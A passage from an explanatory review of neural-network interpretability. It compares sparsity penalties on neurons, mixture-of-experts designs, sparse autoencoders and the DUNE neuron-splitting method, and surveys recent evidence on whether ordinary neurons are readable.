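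The comparison between the ordinary network and the four-expert one is the most reliable. When several experts are active, the result depends on how the measure counts them, and the paper's two descriptions of the counting agree only when one expert is active. Under one description, the figure for 20 experts would be five times too low.

The ordinary network had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This comparison held memory constant, which gave the ordinary network four to five times as many active dimensions. In smaller experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues instead held the number of active dimensions constant and added experts, which lowered the average loss. Less superposition therefore came with higher loss at a fixed total size, but not at a fixed amount of computation. These results concern learned features rather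 than individual neurons. The hidden layers were linear, and the researchers note that neurons can remain polysemantic when features do not interfere.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons in 12 language models could predict each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and computer code. In the mixture-of-experts models, the best neuron was often nearly perfect, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, did better than an ordinary model with 7 billion. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also did better. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25 per cent.

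This is encouraging, because developers choose these models for their performance, and any gain in clarity would come without a loss of performance. But the test favours these models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer and included only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done part of the sorting. The accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of the concept's examples that are found with the share of "yes" answers that are correct. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens contain the concept, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.95.

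The test also measures whether a concept has its own neuron, not whether that neuron has only one meaning. A neuron for LaTeX brackets could also respond to recipes and still score well if the test contained few recipes. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that the experts are fully monosemantic.

Some models are designed more directly for interpretability. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that accounts for sparsity to reduce polysemanticity. Monet greatly increases the number of experts so that people can edit a model's abilities by switching experts on or off.

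### Possible benefits of monosemantic neurons

A penalty might improve some kinds of performance that the task loss does not measure, such as robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. With superposition, an attacker can activate many features a little so that their interference adds up. If 50 features each contribute 0.02 to the wrong output, the total is 1, as much as a feature that is present would contribute. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

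Shi and colleagues consider the broader evidence mixed. In one set of toy experiments, adversarial attacks stopped working once the network had a dimension for every class, but that network was also wider than the vulnerable ones. In one study, training against attacks reduced the number of features per dimension, but in another, the effective number of features could rise as networks became more robust. These studies all examined learned features, and none tested a penalty on neurons.

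Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks on data from separate clusters, each with its own rule for computing the answer. Many neurons specialised in one cluster without any penalty. The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, such a network can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of clusters, while methods that use one shared representation for all the clusters need a number that grows faster than any polynomial. In experiments with one or two clusters, the best shared method did about as well as the network, and the network's advantage appeared as the number of clusters increased.

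Networks with activation functions that multiply two signals together learned from fewer examples than networks with ReLU or GELU. With ReGLU, one of these functions, 96 per cent of the specialised neurons were monosemantic, compared with 66 per cent for ReLU. This suggests that a network can have monosemantic neurons and perform well when the task divides into separate parts. However, the proof compares neural networks with a different kind of method, so it does not show that making a network's neurons more monosemantic would improve its performance.

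*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* provides evidence from larger models by comparing neurons in separately trained models. Two neurons match if each is the neuron in its own model whose activations, across many inputs, correlate most strongly with the other's. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion, the number of matching neurons grew as the total number raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60 per cent.

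The matching neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others remained less selective. The study explains this with a model in which the most important features get their own neurons and a growing number of less important features share the rest. Better performance therefore comes with more neurons of both kinds, which makes it hard to credit either kind with the improvement. If the explanation is right, a penalty would have little effect on the most important features. It would act mainly on neurons that carry many minor features, which a network of fixed width would have to drop.

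## Separating the features after training instead

An alternative to adding a penalty is to train the network as usual and separate the features afterwards. Methods that do this cannot make the network perform worse, so a penalty is worth using only if it gives a clearer or more reliable view of the network than they do.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders after giving up on training language models without polysemantic neurons. They trained autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion samples of neuron activations from the one-layer, 512-neuron language model described at the start. The autoencoder they studied most closely has 4,096 units, eight for every neuron.

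For each list of activations x, the autoencoder first computes how active each unit is,

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

and then rebuilds x from the active units,

x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The matrix W and the biases b and c are learned. So is dᵢ, a list of 512 numbers that gives the direction of feature i in the space of neurons. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty. Each direction dᵢ has length one, so the autoencoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and enlarging dᵢ to match. The method therefore uses the same activity penalty as before, but applies it to a second network that has far more room and doesn't have to perform the original task.

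One of the 4,096 units responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the unit and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The unit's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations best match the unit's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

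For a more general comparison, one of the researchers rated 162 autoencoder units and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median autoencoder unit scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings because it includes weak activations, where extra meanings tend to appear.

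### Why squared error helps

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations instead of predicting words, so it can use squared error. In the earlier example with four features, using squared error removes the advantage that a next-word loss gives a polysemantic neuron.

Squared error alone is not enough to separate the features, since the toy models of superposition used it too. The extra units and the L1 penalty also matter. With 4,096 units, there is rarely a tradeoff between representing one feature clearly and representing two ambiguously, and the penalty makes the autoencoder less likely to spread a rare feature over several units.

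The same penalty can also produce misleading units. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a unit for words that start with S fails to respond to the word "short". Suppose "short" involves two features at right angles, "starts with S" and the word itself, each with a strength of 1. Two separate units would incur a penalty of 2. A single unit that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only 1.41 to reconstruct the input equally well. Training therefore favours the single unit, and the "starts with S" unit does not activate, so anyone using it to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

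### What the reconstruction leaves out

The L1 penalty also makes the reconstruction too weak. If one feature of strength a is present and the autoencoder gives it activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one weaker than 0.1 disappears. Newer autoencoders avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the most active units instead of penalising their activations.

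Bricken and colleagues measured how much the autoencoder's reconstructions missed by substituting them for the layer's activations. This raised the model's loss by 21 per cent of the increase caused by setting the whole layer to zero. An autoencoder with 131,072 units reduced the figure to 5.5 per cent. The model can still run on its original activations, so its performance need not suffer, but the units do not explain what the reconstructions miss. That remainder may also be harder to explain than its size suggests, because Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features that each contribute very little.

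An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with the right number of units. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Penalties also do poorly on rare features.

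Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained autoencoders on real language models with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one comparison, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of whether single units correspond to known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

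Autoencoders may still learn something. One of the versions let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed above 0.8, so it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. But good results on the usual scores clearly don't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also often share fewer than half of their features, although the common and clear ones tend to be stable.

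### Splitting a neuron without any error

DUNE, a method by Bağcı and colleagues, avoids reconstruction error by dividing each neuron into subunits that add up to it. For each of the inputs that activate the neuron most, DUNE computes the list of products that Foote calls the neuron embedding, which shows how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. It then scales these lists to length one and clusters them with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, and each cluster becomes a subunit.

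The next step divides the neuron's weights. If an earlier unit matters much more for some clusters than for the rest, those clusters' subunits get its whole weight and share it equally. If there is no clear winner, all the subunits get equal shares. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 on a fur detector, 3 on a wheel detector and 1 on a brightness detector, and its top inputs form a cat cluster and a car cluster. The weights are then:

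| | Fur | Wheels | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

On a bright picture of a cat, with inputs (1, 0, 1), the cat subunit gives 2.5 and the car subunit gives 0.5, which add up to the original neuron's total of 3. DUNE divides the bias in a similar way, so the sum matches the original total for every input. The nonlinear function then acts on the sum as before.

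Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of the image network DINOv2. The coherence score in the table measures how similar a unit's top examples are to each other in the network's representation. SIM@1 is the description-based score from earlier. The last two columns compare the rebuilt layer with the original.

| Units | Coherence | SIM@1 | Classification accuracy (%) | Variation reproduced (%) |
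|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Standard autoencoder | 19.32 | 0.11 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.56 | 0.33 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.92 | 0.32 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 0.34 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE had the highest coherence without any loss of accuracy. Its lead was much smaller on SIM@1, where it beat the best autoencoder by about as much as its own runs varied. When three vision-language models judged the top images, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF. Its subunits are clearer than the neurons but probably not monosemantic. In the ideal case described earlier, where a neuron is the sum of equally strong features, a SIM@1 of 0.34 would correspond to about nine features per subunit.

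Any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would reproduce the network exactly, so the perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the subunits are the right ones. The evidence has to come from the coherence scores, which are all proxies, and from interventions. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for a concept such as "cake" in an image-captioning model. At several levels of removal, the captions still mentioned more of the other objects than when the researchers suppressed the original neurons or autoencoder units.

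Unlike an autoencoder's features, most of DUNE's subunits are also active to some extent on every input, and their activations can be negative. Because the method treats each neuron separately, subunits of different neurons can represent the same concept, so a feature spread over 27 neurons would remain spread out. So far, DUNE applies only to linear layers and simple convolutions, not to attention.

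### Small circuits made of ordinary neurons

Both methods assume that the original neurons are poor units for explaining a network. Arora and colleagues questioned this assumption by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing those neurons instead nearly eliminated it. Circuits of autoencoder features needed about as many units.

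Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders for two reasons. They built circuits from an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream, which are mixtures of neurons with no nonlinear function of their own, and these circuits were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons. They also estimated each unit's effect with a noisy method, and a more accurate one closed the remaining gap. If anything, the new comparison favoured the autoencoders, because it let their circuits include the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, as a unit.

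The neurons in these circuits can also be readable. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

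None of this shows that the neurons are monosemantic. As in the weight-sparse models, a neuron's other meanings can go unnoticed when the task doesn't involve them. Explaining what a model does on a particular input may therefore not require removing polysemantic neurons. They are still an obstacle to Elhage and colleagues' goal of listing everything the model represents, because that list must also include meanings absent from that input.

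Other recent work also supports using neurons as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A companion study found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, which may be why context is usually enough to tell a neuron's meanings apart.

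Cammarata, who helped describe the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons, and blames problems with the architecture and weak tools for interpreting neurons. He finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. If others confirm this, ordinary design changes have already achieved much of what a penalty is meant to achieve, at least in image networks. For now it is a working hypothesis in an informal essay, and "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than the checks described earlier.

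### Confidence in autoencoders in late 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but fewer expect them to explain a network completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In one of the talk's case studies, the method that worked was subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

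Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new variant. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations into text, partly because the output of the older tools is hard to interpret.

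For concepts that researchers can name in advance, simple classifiers trained on labelled activations are often a better tool than autoencoders. Barez and colleagues report that such classifiers have outperformed autoencoders at detecting concepts. However, classifiers cannot discover features that nobody thought to label, which remains the main reason to use an autoencoder and would also be a reason to use a penalty.

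### Comparing the two routes

Separating the features after training gives better task performance than a penalty does, unless the penalty is weak or the polysemanticity was accidental. The best argument for a penalty is faithfulness. The penalised network computes with the same neurons that researchers interpret, so there is no reconstruction error and no second model whose features might be artefacts. If two autoencoders find different features in the same network, they cannot both have found its true features. Two penalised networks with different neurons don't raise this problem, because they are different networks. However, findings about a penalised network may not hold for the ordinary network that people use. DUNE is exact and leaves the network unchanged, but it doesn't settle whether its subunits are meaningful.

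Training one autoencoder on one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single A100 chip, so all 26 layers would take roughly 300 hours. Barez and colleagues report that more elaborate tools that link the layers took 3,844 hours on faster H100 chips for a model with 9 billion parameters. A simple penalty adds little computation to each training step, but finding a good λ means training the whole network several times. The penalty also commits the developer to one idea of what a feature is, whereas researchers can later apply a better autoencoder to the same network.

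An autoencoder may also miss some of the network's features, especially rare ones. A penalised network may keep features where the score does not detect them, or drop them altogether. Dropped features need no explanation, but without them the network is a poor guide to what an ordinary model represents.

Elhage and colleagues also proposed combining the two approaches. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which Miller and others fine-tune a language model jointly with an autoencoder while keeping the feature directions at right angles to each other. This limits superposition, so that each list of activations has only one possible decomposition and the autoencoder can recover it reliably. This kind of training only has to make the features easy to separate, rather than give every neuron a single meaning, so it may reduce performance less.
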